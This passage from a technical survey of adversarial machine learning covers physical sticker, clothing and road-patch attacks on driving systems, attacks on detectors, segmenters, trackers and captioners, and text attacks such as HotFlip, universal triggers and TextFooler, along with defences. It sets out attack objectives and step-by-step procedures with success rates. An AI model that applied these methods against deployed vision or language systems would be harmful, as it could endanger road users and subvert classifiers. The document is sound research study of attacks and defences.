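The 15 fixed positions were 5 to 40 feet (1.5 to 12 metres) from the sign. The videos were filmed from a car that started about 250 feet away and drove at up to 20 miles per hour. The graffiti stickers failed to fool the classifier only at 5 and 10 feet, so viewing the sign from farther away did not prevent the attack.

However, the researchers had cropped the sign out of each picture by hand. With looser, partly random crops, the abstract stickers produced the chosen label 70% of the time on the US classifier and 60% on the German one. In October 2017, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, which used data from Eykholt's group, pointed out that a car must also find the sign before it can classify it.

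Two months later, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), three of the researchers who had raised the July objection, fooled both YOLO and another standard detector, Faster R-CNN, in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*. Their perturbations had to be large, but they worked across video sequences and on physical objects. Eykholt's group also extended its sticker attack to YOLO. The July objection holds up fairly well for faint perturbations designed for a single view, but not for visible patterns designed to work from many views.

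### Clothing that hides people

To hide a person from an object detector, an attacker looks for a pattern that, on average over many pictures of people, lowers the detector's confidence that anyone is there. Adversarial clothing is harder to design than an adversarial stop sign because cloth folds, and a patch on the chest disappears from view when the wearer turns. AdvTexture and AdvCaT therefore cover whole garments with a pattern.

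*Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) tested both patterns in the physical world against Faster R-CNN. The detector's average precision, which is 100% when it finds everyone without false alarms, was 0.23% with AdvTexture and 5.94% with AdvCaT.

Adversarial patterns often work less well in front of a camera than in a simulator. *Project noRecognition* (Paganini, 2026) describes tests of 31 million patterns against surveillance AI, with promising results but a large gap between simulation and real use. In *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026), a printed camouflage pattern on a 1:18 model car fooled three groups of networks between 66% and 73% of the time, less often than in the simulator.

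### Production cars and driving systems

Most road-sign attacks had been tested only on researchers' own models before *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024; presented February 2025). The team rebuilt three published attacks, including Eykholt's, and tested them on four recent cars from leading US brands. They used two surrogate models to compute stickers meant to hide stop signs and 25 mph signs, then drove each car past the altered signs three times.

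The attacks failed every time in 28 of 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and surrogate model, and succeeded every time in the other two, both against the same car's stop-sign recognition. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with the average of 51.6% that the original papers reported for transfer between models.

Wang and colleagues suspected that the cars' memory was one reason. They showed a sign to a parked car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded to the missing sign. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack must work every time the car could detect the sign, while a fake sign needs to be detected only once. Suppose the car has ten independent chances to detect a sign. An attack with a 90% chance of hiding the sign each time will hide it all ten times in only 35% of cases. A fake sign with a 10% chance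 of being detected each time will be detected at least once in 65% of cases.

When the group accounted for this memory, some attacks with published success rates of about 50% to 90% succeeded at most 6.6% of the time, even with full access to the model. But memory cannot explain all the failures on the road, because the one car without it resisted every attack and the car that two attacks fooled had it. Poor transfer from the surrogates is a simpler explanation for those results. The tests also took place in sunshine at 5 miles per hour, so they provide little evidence about other conditions.

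Other parts of a driving system can also compensate for a mistake. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites work in which attacks made a detector miss more than 70% of objects but had no effect on a full system with tracking, planning and control. But it also cites a patch on the road surface that made an automated lane-centring system steer the car out of its lane before a driver could react.

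Newer driving systems may plan a route directly from camera images. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested patches on such planners in simulation. For one of them, DiffusionDrive, the share of cases in which the car came dangerously close to a collision rose from 4.9% to 22.8%. In a single driving log, the patch never made the car leave the road or drive the wrong way.

An attacker may not need a neural network. In *Illusion of Depth* (September 2026), Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues used simple repeating patterns to attack stereo cameras, which estimate distance by matching points between two pictures. On one commercial camera, the patterns made obstacles appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer. In a real driving test, half a second of exposure to the patterns was enough to trigger emergency braking in a popular self-driving framework.

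### Defences against patches

A patch is concentrated in one place, so many defences try to find and remove it. One such defence, Segment and Complete, raised Faster R-CNN's average precision from 0.23% to 60.8% against AdvTexture but made no difference against AdvCaT. JPEG compression raised average precision to 18.8% against AdvCaT but did not help against AdvTexture. The spectral-decomposition paper's defence, combined with adversarial training, scored at least 89.6% against natural-looking patches in digital tests.

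*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) found that adaptive attacks could substantially bypass existing defences. Defences that used complex or random models held up better, which the paper attributes partly to the difficulty of computing useful gradients through them. This difficulty is weak evidence of robustness, because diffusion purifiers for ordinary perturbations seemed robust for the same reason until testers corrected the gradient. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) adds that a shortage of shared patch datasets has held back the development of defences.

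If a patch is no larger than a known size, masking can be used to prove that the patch cannot cause an undetected error on a given picture. The defender makes copies of the picture with different regions covered, so that at least one copy hides the whole patch wherever it is. If the classifier labels the clean picture correctly under every mask, it will also label that copy correctly. The attacker therefore cannot make all the copies agree on a wrong label, and the defender treats any disagreement as a warning.

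Several certified defences use masks, including PatchGuard, PatchCleanser and *MRCert* (October 2026). A mask can also cover the part of an object that identifies it, which may cause a false alarm on a clean picture. Larger patches require larger masks, so this approach is hard to extend to clothing or camouflage that covers most of the object.

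## Attacks on detection, segmentation and other vision tasks

A classifier gives one label per picture, so an attacker has only one output to change. An object detector outputs a list of boxes, each with a label and a confidence score, and a segmentation network labels every pixel. The attacker has to choose which of these outputs to corrupt and combine them into one loss with a usable gradient. Detectors also discard any box that overlaps too much with a higher-scoring one, a step called non-maximum suppression. A slight change to the picture can change which boxes survive, so an attacker who has corrupted one set of boxes may face a different set.

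Segmentation is usually scored by intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of pixels that both the network and the correct map assign to a class, divided by the number that either assigns to it. If a dog covers 100 pixels and the network labels 120 pixels "dog", 80 of them correctly, the IoU is 80/140, or 57%. Mean IoU averages this over the classes. Detectors are usually scored by mean average precision, which is the mean of the average precision for each class.

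### Dense adversary generation

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, treated both tasks as many classifications on the same picture. Each pixel or box is a target tₙ with a correct label lₙ, and the attacker assigns it a wrong label l′ₙ. If f(t, l) is the logit of label l at target t, the attack solves:

minimise the sum over n of [ f(tₙ, lₙ) − f(tₙ, l′ₙ) ]

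The wrong labels come from shuffling the classes once per picture, so every dog pixel might get the label "train". The attack, called dense adversary generation (DAG), then repeats four operations:

1. List the targets that the network still labels correctly.
2. Add up the gradients of their logit differences and ignore all other targets.
3. Scale the result so that no pixel value changes by more than half a grey level, and change the picture by that amount in the direction that lowers the sum.
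4. Stop if the list is empty, or after 200 steps for segmentation and 150 for detection.

DAG's shrinking list of targets matters because a plain sum of the correct labels' leads over all targets can fall without any label changing. Suppose the correct label leads by 4 at one pixel and the wrong label leads by 3 at another. Widening the wrong label's lead to 10 lowers the sum by 7 but changes no label. Carlini and Wagner's logit margin avoids this by stopping at zero once the wrong label is ahead. DAG extends that idea to thousands of targets but drops the search for the constant c. It also has no fixed budget, so the size of the perturbation depends on the number of steps, which averaged between 32 and 54 on four networks. The root-mean-square change per pixel was below one grey level.

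Attacking detection required an extra step. A picture of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 pixels but about 25 million possible boxes, which Faster R-CNN narrows down to about 300 proposals before labelling them. When Xie and colleagues attacked only those proposals, the altered picture could produce new ones that the network still labelled correctly. They therefore raised the overlap above which the network discards proposals from 0.7 to 0.9, which left about 3,000 per picture. They then attacked the proposals that overlapped a real object and gave its class more than 10% confidence. Any new box would then probably lie within a few pixels of one they had already corrupted. This let them handle the discarding step without differentiating it.

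The table shows mean IoU for the two segmentation networks and mean average precision for the two detectors. For the last column, the researchers shuffled the rows and columns of each perturbation before adding it.

| Network | Clean | DAG | Shuffled perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCN with AlexNet (segmentation) | 48.0% | 4.0% | 48.0% |
| FCN with VGG-16 (segmentation) | 65.5% | 4.1% | 65.5% |
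| Faster R-CNN with ZFNet (detection) | 58.7% | 3.6% | 58.3% |
| Faster R-CNN with VGG-16 (detection) | 69.1% | 5.9% | 68.7% |

Shuffling the perturbation keeps its size but destroys its pattern, so nearly all the damage came from the pattern, as in the 2013 experiments with random noise.

Transfer depended more on the network's design than on its task. Perturbations made on the ZFNet detector lowered the VGG-16 detector's score by only about 3 points, while those made on the VGG-16 segmentation network lowered it by more than 12. Adding together perturbations from four networks lowered the score of a detector not used to make them from 80.2% to 64.5%, in a test on only 110 images.

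### Detectors in 2026

Later attacks give the attacker more control over how a detector fails. TOG, which Ka-Ho Chow and colleagues published in 2020, can make a detector miss objects, report objects that are not there, or mislabel the objects it finds. Other attacks make the detector produce so many boxes that discarding the duplicates slows it down.

Researchers still use DAG to test detectors. In *LipSSD*, Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026) ran it against SSD, a common detector, and against a version of SSD built mostly from 1-Lipschitz layers, which cannot amplify a perturbation. The scores are mean average precision on Pascal VOC, a standard set of everyday photographs, with perturbations limited to an L2 norm of 3.

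| Detector | Clean | PGD on the labels | DAG | TOG, vanishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SSD | 78.7% | 1.8% | 0.0% | 2.2% |
| LipSSD | 56.6% | 16.6% | 25.7% | 37.4% |

LipSSD loses 22 points on clean images, a large drop, and has no robustness certificate. The part that positions the boxes is unconstrained, and matching and discarding boxes make guarantees hard to obtain.

As with classifiers, adversarial training helps detectors mainly against the attacks used in training. With a larger perturbation budget of 5, an adversarially trained SSD had 33.3% accuracy under an attack on box positions that it had seen in training, but 15.1% under DAG, which it had not seen. Combining adversarial training with a looser version of the constrained layers raised accuracy under DAG to 20.3%, and under the mislabelling attack from 38.4% to 53.7%.

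The results on KITTI, a set of driving scenes, look much better. LipSSD scored 76.8% on clean pictures and at least 65.3% under each of six attacks, while ordinary SSD fell from 79.8% to between 20.9% and 34.8%. But the attacks could change each 1,024-by-1,024-pixel picture by an L2 distance of at most 1. Spread evenly, that is about a seventh of a grey level per value, less than an image file can record.

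### Reweighting the pixels

Early attacks on segmentation ran FGSM or PGD on the cross-entropy averaged over all pixels. They needed many steps, so tests with few steps made the networks look robust. In 2018, Anurag Arnab and colleagues found that adversarial images for segmentation often stopped working when rescaled. Such results encouraged the belief that segmentation networks were inherently more robust than classifiers. Matyasko, Lou and colleagues (2026) call this belief mistaken in *TsallisPGD*.

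The problem was the cross-entropy loss, which produces larger gradients for pixels the attacker has already fooled than for those still to be fooled. With two classes, the gradient of a pixel's loss with respect to its logits has length √2 · (1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of the correct label. A correctly labelled pixel with p = 0.9 has a gradient of length 0.14, while a misclassified pixel with p = 0.01 has one of length 1.40, ten times as large.

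Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *SegPGD*, kept PGD's random start, sign step and clipping, and changed only the weights:

loss = (1 − λ) · (sum over correct pixels) + λ · (sum over fooled pixels), divided by the number of pixels

λ = (k − 1) / 2K at step k of K

At the first step λ is zero, so only the correctly labelled pixels count. Halfway through a 100-step attack λ is about 0.25, and a correctly labelled pixel counts three times as much as a fooled one. By the end the two count almost equally. Keeping λ at zero throughout, roughly as DAG does, works less well because the attack ignores the pixels it has fooled, and some of them revert to the correct label.

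### How the robust segmentation models fell

DDC-AT, a form of adversarial training from 2021, was an early attempt at a robust segmentation network. The table shows how one model trained this way performed on Pascal VOC as the tests got stronger, always with an L-infinity budget of 8/255.

| Test | Published | Mean IoU |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | | 75.9% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 2022 | 28.5% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 2022 | 10.5% |
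| SegPGD, 300 steps | 2023 | 1.3% |
| SEA, several attacks combined | 2023 | 0.0% |

The first three figures come from Gu and colleagues, and the other two from Croce, Singh and Hein (2023), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*. SEA is a counterpart of AutoAttack for segmentation. One of its losses ignores pixels it has already fooled, and another, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, has a gradient that shrinks towards zero as a pixel becomes confidently wrong. Attacks on classifiers would normally avoid such a loss because it doesn't help change a confident wrong answer. In segmentation, the shrinking gradient is useful because it lets the attack focus on the remaining pixels.

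Gu's group had proposed adversarial training with SegPGD as an improvement on DDC-AT. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024) retrained both kinds of model with the published code, because the original weights were not public, and ran ten attacks on every image. Networks trained on an equal mix of clean and adversarial images, as the developers of both methods had recommended, classified at most about 0.5% of pixels correctly under attack.

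Training only on adversarial images gave better figures, but some were misleading because about three quarters of the pixels in the data set are background. One network still labelled 46.2% of pixels correctly under attack, but its accuracy on the objects was 9.1%.

Croce and colleagues had more success by starting from a classifier already trained for robustness on ImageNet. Their network labelled 92.7% of pixels correctly on clean pictures and 71.7% under SEA at 8/255, an improvement over 0.0%. But Halmosi's group found that it protected large objects better than small ones. Pooling pixels across pictures can hide this difference. Suppose a class appears in two pictures, once as an object of 10,000 pixels that the network labels perfectly and once as an object of 100 pixels that the attack erases. Pooling gives an IoU of 99%, while averaging the scores for the two pictures gives 50%. For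 one of Croce's networks, mean IoU under attack was 32.8% with pooling and 13.2% when Halmosi's group averaged over pictures. In one example, the attack deleted small birds from the network's output but left much of a large one.

In the latest refinement of the weights, Matyasko and colleagues multiply each pixel's cross-entropy gradient by p^(1−q) and raise q steadily from −2 to 1 during the attack. At q = −2 the weight is p³, which is 0.73 for a pixel with p = 0.9 and one millionth for a pixel with p = 0.01. At q = 1 every weight is 1, which gives ordinary cross-entropy. Over 21 combinations of network, data set and budget, this attack had the best average rank among six attacks. On Croce's network at a budget of 12/255, it reduced pixel accuracy to 30.7%, compared with 53.1% for plain cross-entropy. SEA, which combines several attacks, had already reached 28.1% in the 2023 tests, so a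 combination remains the safer measure of robustness.

### Losing a moving target

A tracker follows one object through a video. SiamRPN++, a leading tracker in 2020, compares a crop of the object from the first frame with a search region around the object's last known position. It outputs a map of scores, which are high where the object probably is, and adjustments to the position and size of the bounding box around the object.

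Yan, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Cooling-Shrinking Attack*, attacked both outputs. At every location where the clean picture gives the object a high probability, their loss includes

cooling = max(object score − background score, −5)

shrinking = max(width factor, −5) + max(height factor, −5)

Minimising the cooling term lowers the scores where the object is, and minimising the shrinking term makes the box smaller. The shrinking error builds up because the size of each search region depends on the previous box. A box that loses a tenth of its width in every frame has lost about two thirds of its width after ten frames. The limits of −5 stop the attack from enlarging the perturbation once the tracker is clearly wrong, just as κ does in the Carlini-Wagner attack.

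The constraint is also familiar, a penalty on L2 distance instead of a fixed budget, but Yan and colleagues changed how the perturbation is found. Video leaves little time for hundreds of gradient steps per frame, so they trained a second network on more than 10,000 videos to produce the perturbation in a single pass. The tracker then lost its object, followed similar ones nearby, or drew shrinking boxes around an object that was getting larger. The same perturbations also fooled trackers of other designs, including DiMP.

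### Choosing the words of a caption

Captioning networks write a sentence one word at a time, choosing each word from a vocabulary by its logit. Treating every possible sentence as a class would be hopeless, so Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Attacking Visual Language Grounding with Adversarial Examples*, treated every word as one. Their attack, Show-and-Fool, solves:

minimise ‖r‖² + c · Σₜ max(−1, largest other logit at position t − logit of the wanted word at position t)

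To compute the logits at each position, the attack feeds the network the earlier words of the target caption. Almost everything else comes from Carlini and Wagner, including the squared L2 distance, the tanh change of variable, the Adam optimiser and the binary search for c.

Chen and colleagues took 1,000 photographs and assigned each a target caption from another picture. The network produced exactly that caption for 95.8% of the attacked photographs. For example, it captioned a photograph of a stop sign "A brown teddy bear laying on top of a bed".

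A looser version requires only that the caption include certain keywords, in any order. For each keyword, the loss uses the smallest margin over all positions, so the word can appear wherever it fits most easily. The loss may then favour the same position for two keywords. If "dog" and "cat" are the two most likely second words, both margins are small, but only one can be the second word. Once a keyword has the highest logit at a position, the attack therefore blocks that position for all other keywords. This version succeeded even more often than the one for whole captions.

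### A patch that disturbs motion estimates

Optical flow is the apparent motion of every pixel between two video frames, so a network that estimates it outputs an arrow for each pixel instead of a class label. In *Attacking Optical Flow* (2019), Anurag Ranjan and colleagues adapted the adversarial patch of 2017 to this task. They kept the averaging over scenes, positions and rotations, but replaced the classification loss with the cosine similarity between the arrows the network outputs with and without the patch. The similarity is 1 if an arrow keeps its direction and −1 if it reverses, and the attack minimises the average. The attack doesn't need the true motion, because it uses the network's output on the clean frames as the reference.

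The patch covered less than 1% of the image, yet it disturbed the estimated optical flow well beyond its edges and sometimes erased the motion of whole objects. The damage depended on the network's design. Encoder-decoder networks, which compress the frames and then expand them, were very sensitive. Networks that estimate motion first on a small copy of the frames and then on larger ones were less affected, and classical methods without neural networks withstood the attack.

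### Changing colour, shape or a face

Some attacks preserve a picture's meaning but exceed the usual perturbation budgets. Moving a sharp black edge by one pixel on a white background changes some pixel values by their full range, the largest possible L-infinity distance, though hardly anyone would notice. Akhtar and colleagues call attacks "unrestricted" if they go further and replace the picture with a generated one that has the same meaning to people.

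Colour attacks can be very simple. In *Semantic Adversarial Examples* (2018), Hossein Hosseini and Radha Poovendran tried random shifts in the hue and saturation of a whole picture, leaving its brightness unchanged, until the network's label changed. The attack uses no gradients, and it reduced the accuracy of a VGG16 network on CIFAR-10 to 5.7%. An altered picture might show a purple horse, which looks strange but is still plainly a horse.

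*Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (2018), by Chaowei Xiao and colleagues, describes an attack that moves pixels short distances instead of changing their values directly. It optimises the displacements with L-BFGS, which was also used in the 2013 attack. The loss adds the Carlini-Wagner margin to a penalty on neighbouring pixels that move differently. Each new pixel value is interpolated from the four pixels nearest to its source point, so the loss is differentiable with respect to the displacements. Nearly every attempt on MNIST succeeded.

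For faces, Ali Dabouei and colleagues reduced the number of variables further in *Fast Geometrically-Perturbed Adversarial Faces* (2018). They used the classifier's gradient to move landmarks, such as the corners of the eyes and mouth, and warped the rest of the face to match. The attack succeeded 99.86% of the time and was about 200 times faster than earlier geometric attacks. A second version kept the parts of the face in a natural arrangement and succeeded 99.96% of the time, but ran at half the speed.

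### Models that answer questions about pictures

Vision-language models take a picture and a question and reply in words. An attacker can still run PGD on the picture, with a loss computed from the words of the answer. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos, 2025) tested this attack on two models with public weights, LLaVA-1.5-13B and Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision, using part of a standard set of questions about photographs. The untargeted attack made both models less accurate. Llama 3.2 Vision was less accurate to begin with but lost fewer points, especially at larger budgets.

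Fox and colleagues conclude that accuracy on clean images does not necessarily predict robustness, which agrees with the earlier results on classifiers. The ranking of the two models is less certain, because a model that starts with lower accuracy has fewer points to lose. If one model falls from 80% to 40% and another from 50% to 25%, the second loses fewer points, but both lose half their accuracy. In segmentation, robustness measured with PGD alone disappeared once researchers tried better losses, which is another reason for caution.

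Defenders have concentrated on the image encoder, which turns an image into features for the language model. Many systems use an encoder from the CLIP family, trained to match images with their captions. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes two methods that train this encoder further on adversarial images. TeCoA trains it to match attacked images with the right text. Robust CLIP needs no labels, because it trains the encoder to give an attacked image the same features that the original encoder gives the clean one. The language model can then use the new encoder without retraining, and it gains some of the encoder's robustness.

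## What language research took from vision

Language researchers tried most of these ideas on text, usually on classifiers that label a film review as positive or negative. An attacker can raise a pixel from 0.50 to 0.51, but can't move a word a hundredth of the way from "good" to "great". A network represents each word by an embedding, a list of numbers looked up in a table. The attacker can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to those numbers, but a small step along it nearly always produces numbers that don't correspond to any word.

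The other obstacle is that readers can see every edit. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, point out that two different texts are never truly indistinguishable. An attack on text therefore has to preserve meaning, and nobody has a formula for that as simple as the L2 distance between two images' pixels.

### Choosing words with the Jacobian

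Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, attacked a film-review classifier using the Jacobian, the table of derivatives behind the saliency-map attack JSMA. The classifier was a recurrent network, which reads text word by word and feeds its state back into itself at each step. The group unrolled this loop into a chain of ordinary layers, one per word, to compute the derivatives in the usual way.

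The Jacobian shows whether each of the 128 numbers in a word's embedding should rise or fall to make the current label less likely. The attack searches a dictionary of 10,000 words for the replacement whose embedding best matches these rises and falls relative to the original. It swaps in that word, then repeats the process on other words until the label changes.

The attack worked on all 2,000 reviews tried, and took an average of 9.18 word swaps in reviews of about 71 words. These reviews all came from the training set, which the network classified perfectly. Its accuracy on test reviews was only 78.21%.

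The attack had no rule to preserve grammar or meaning. In one example, replacing "I" with "Excellent" in the complaint "I wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night" made the network misclassify it. A person can still tell that the reviewer disliked the film, but the sentence is no longer grammatical.

### HotFlip

Matching the pattern of rises and falls ignores how far each number moves. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, instead estimated how much each swap would raise the loss. In terms of embeddings, the estimate is:

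change in loss ≈ (new embedding − old embedding) · gradient

The linear approximation behind FGSM can also estimate how much the loss would rise if one symbol were swapped for another. Suppose the gradient is (2, −1) and a swap changes the embedding from (0, 1) to (1, 0). The difference is (1, −1), so the estimate is 2 × 1 + (−1) × (−1) = 3. A swap to (1, 1) has an estimate of only 2, so the attacker prefers (1, 0). A single gradient can rank every possible swap this way, whereas testing them all would take a separate run of the network for each.

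The gradient can give a poor estimate of a swap's effect because a swap is a large change, and attacks that change whole pixels have the same problem. HotFlip therefore recomputes the gradient after each swap and keeps the ten most promising sequences of swaps instead of only one.

Ebrahimi and colleagues mainly attacked a network that read news stories character by character and sorted them into four topics. They allowed a change only if it produced a string outside the network's vocabulary, since a typo that turns one real word into another is more likely to change the meaning. In one story about a South African township, changing "mood" to "mooP" changed the network's label from world news to science and technology, with 95% confidence. The attack could alter up to 10% of the characters and needed 4.18% on average. It succeeded on more than 90% of stories, even when the network had to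 give the wrong label at least 90% confidence. The changes affected people much less, lowering their median accuracy from 87.5% to 85.7%.

Whole words were harder to attack. Replacing "good" with "bad" can change the classifier's label, but it also changes the correct label. The group therefore required the two words to have similar embeddings and the same part of speech, and did not replace common words such as "the". Under these rules, one or two swaps fooled a film-review classifier on only 41 test sentences, or 2% of those it had classified correctly. In some of the successful cases, the attack made a negative review look positive by strengthening an isolated compliment, for instance by replacing "nice" with "wonderful".

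### Triggers that work on any text

A universal perturbation is one pattern that fools an image classifier on most pictures. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for the equivalent in text, a short sequence of words that produces a chosen answer when placed in front of any input. If z is the trigger and t the target label, the problem is:

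minimise over z the average over all texts x of loss(z followed by x, t)

The search starts with a trigger such as "the the the". It averages the gradient over a batch of texts, uses the HotFlip estimate to list promising replacements for each trigger word, and keeps those that lower the loss most on the batch. Wallace and colleagues also tried projected gradient descent, but it converged more slowly.

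For one film-review classifier, the search produced "zoning tapping fiennes". Putting these three words in front of positive reviews cut the network's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. A one-word trigger cut accuracy to 46%, and a ten-word trigger cut it to 13%.

The group also attacked models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. When the second sentence did follow, adding "nobody" to the front of it cut the accuracy of three models from about 90% to 0.5% or less. The trigger transferred to one of these models, which hadn't been used in the search for it. "Nobody" isn't a perfectly clean adversarial example, because a reader might reasonably take it as a denial, but "championship", which isn't a negative word, worked almost as well.

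Wallace and colleagues found that the triggers matched known biases in the training data, where certain words tend to accompany certain labels. This resembles the argument that image classifiers fail because they use any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not it means anything to people.

Triggers leave the original text intact, which partly avoids the problem of preserving meaning, but a phrase like "zoning tapping fiennes" is easy to notice. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) describes triggers that look natural to people and are therefore harder to detect. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) has the same aim and notes that simple rules can easily catch the older kind.

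### Distracting sentences

Some of the best-known attacks on language models relied little on gradients. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) tested models that answer questions about a paragraph from Wikipedia. They automatically added a sentence to the paragraph to distract the model without misleading a person. According to *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), the added sentence looks similar to the question but does not contradict the correct answer.

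Jia and Liang measured F1, a score based on how many words the model's answer shares with the correct one. Their attack lowered the average across sixteen published models from 75% to 36%. When the attack could add ungrammatical strings of words, the average for four models fell to 7%.

These sentences are adversarial examples by the usual definition, but they are not small perturbations. Image attacks work because models are too sensitive to changes that people cannot see. The models Jia and Liang attacked were arguably not sensitive enough, since they treated a sentence about something else as if it answered the question. Wallace and colleagues later combined the two approaches by using gradients to find ten-word additions that made a model give a false answer of their choice. The additions worked on nearly half of the "who", "when" and "where" questions put to the model used in the search.

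### Searching through synonyms

Query attacks also moved to text. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018) introduced a black-box attack that improves a population of altered texts by swapping words for synonyms, much as the one-pixel attack improved a population of guesses. TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, introduced a year later, is simpler and uses far fewer queries:

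1. Delete each word in turn and record how much the correct label's score falls. Rank the words by this effect, leaving out common ones such as "the".
2. Take the highest-ranked word and list up to 50 synonyms, meaning words whose embeddings have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the original.
3. Discard synonyms with a different part of speech, and any that make the whole sentence too different according to a separate network that compares sentences.
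4. If any remaining synonym changes the label, use the one that keeps the sentence most similar and stop. Otherwise, use the one that lowers the correct label's score most and go on to the next word.

The main target was BERT, a network trained on a large amount of general text and then adapted to each task. On long film reviews from the website IMDB, TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy from 90.9% to 13.6% by changing 6.1% of the words, using an average of 1,134 queries. Much of the drop depended on the ranking in step 1. On short reviews, accuracy fell from 86.0% to 11.5% with the ranking, but only to 68.3% when the attack changed the same share of words chosen at random.

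Jin and colleagues had people check 100 altered short reviews. Their labels matched those of the originals 92% of the time, and they rated the similarity at 0.91 out of 1 on average. Morris and colleagues thought people might call two sentences "similar" merely because most of the words were the same, so they asked whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The results were much less favourable. TextFooler averaged 3.28, close to "not sure", and the 2018 attack averaged 2.70. In one case, TextFooler turned a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

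A grammar checker found more errors in half of TextFooler's altered texts than in the originals. People shown a mix of real and altered short reviews told them apart 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. *Elephant in the Room* (2020) likewise found that most attacks fooled the classifier, but often with unnatural language that did not properly preserve the original label.

Morris and colleagues then added the grammar checker and raised the required similarity to 0.9 for words and 0.98 for sentences, levels at which people on average agreed that the meaning was the same. The table shows how often TextFooler fooled BERT before and after these changes.

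| Data set | Original rules | Stricter rules |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp business reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Short film reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI (sentence pairs) | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | 95.1% | 14.8% |

Most of TextFooler's original successes therefore depended on loose rules. The figures under stricter rules are closer to the 2% that Ebrahimi's group found for whole words two years before TextFooler. They cover only synonyms, so they do not show that BERT was robust to other attacks, such as rewriting the whole sentence.

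The same study by Morris and colleagues also retested a claim by Jin and colleagues that their attack succeeded more often than the 2018 one. When both search methods followed the same rules, the older one had a slightly higher success rate (95.0% against 91.1% with loose rules, and 12.0% against 10.6% with strict ones), but it needed at least 40 times as many queries. An easier test can also make an image attack look better than it is, but image researchers can at least agree to limit each pixel change to 8/255.

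### Adversarial training on embeddings

Embeddings are continuous, so a defender who only wants to train a network can perturb them without finding a real word. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, added this perturbation to the embeddings of each text:

r = ε · g / ‖g‖₂

Here g is the gradient of the loss with respect to all the embeddings in the text, so if the loss is linear, r increases it the most for a given L2 norm. A network could make perturbations of a fixed size harmless by learning very large embeddings. To prevent this, the group rescaled the embeddings to a standard size.

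They intended the method to improve accuracy on ordinary text. It was not meant as a defence, because the perturbed embeddings match no word and an attacker presumably cannot reach that layer. On IMDB reviews, it cut the error rate from 7.39% to 6.21%, while random noise of a similar kind lowered it only to 7.20%. Another version penalises any change in the network's probabilities, which requires no labels, so it could also learn from unlabelled reviews. Its error rate was 5.91%.

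Adversarial training also improved the word embeddings. After ordinary training, "bad" was the third-nearest word to "good", since both words fit the same places in a sentence. After adversarial training it was 19th, probably because a small change to the embedding could reverse a review's meaning if the two words stayed close together.

*FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) used several PGD steps on the embeddings instead of one. Each step also yields weight gradients with little extra computation, and FreeLB averages these before updating the weights once. On GLUE, a set of nine language tasks, it raised the score of a small version of BERT from 78.3 to 79.4 and that of RoBERTa-large, a stronger network, from 88.5 to 88.8.

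In vision, adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean images. The difference may be partly because Miyato and colleagues tuned the budget, ε, for accuracy on held-out reviews, whereas vision researchers set it based on what an attacker might do.

Zhu and colleagues argue that an attacker who can alter embeddings is strictly stronger than one who can only change text. This holds only if the perturbation budget is large enough to reach the embeddings of other words. Ebrahimi and colleagues compared the two kinds of training on their news classifier, using HotFlip as the attack.

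| Training | Error rate on clean text | HotFlip success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.27% | 98.16% |
| Random character changes | 8.60% | 95.63% |
| Perturbed embeddings | 8.03% | 87.43% |
| HotFlip character changes | 7.65% | 69.32% |

Training on real character changes protected the model better than training on perturbed embeddings, but the attack still succeeded more than two thirds of the time. To save time during training, the group made all the changes at once from a single gradient, while the test attack recomputed the gradient after each change. Image classifiers trained on FGSM examples failed against iterative attacks for a similar reason.

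Adversarial training has had contradictory results against attacks that replace whole words. Jin and colleagues reported that adding TextFooler's altered texts to the training data raised BERT's accuracy under attack from 11.5% to 18.7% on short film reviews. Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment and found no significant change in robustness. Adversarial training had also failed against the 2018 attack.

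### A certificate for synonyms

Randomised smoothing certifies a majority vote over noisy copies of an image, but Gaussian noise cannot be added directly to words. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) instead makes many copies of a text, replaces each word with a random choice from a list of up to 100 related words (which can include the word itself), and takes a majority vote over the classifier's predictions.

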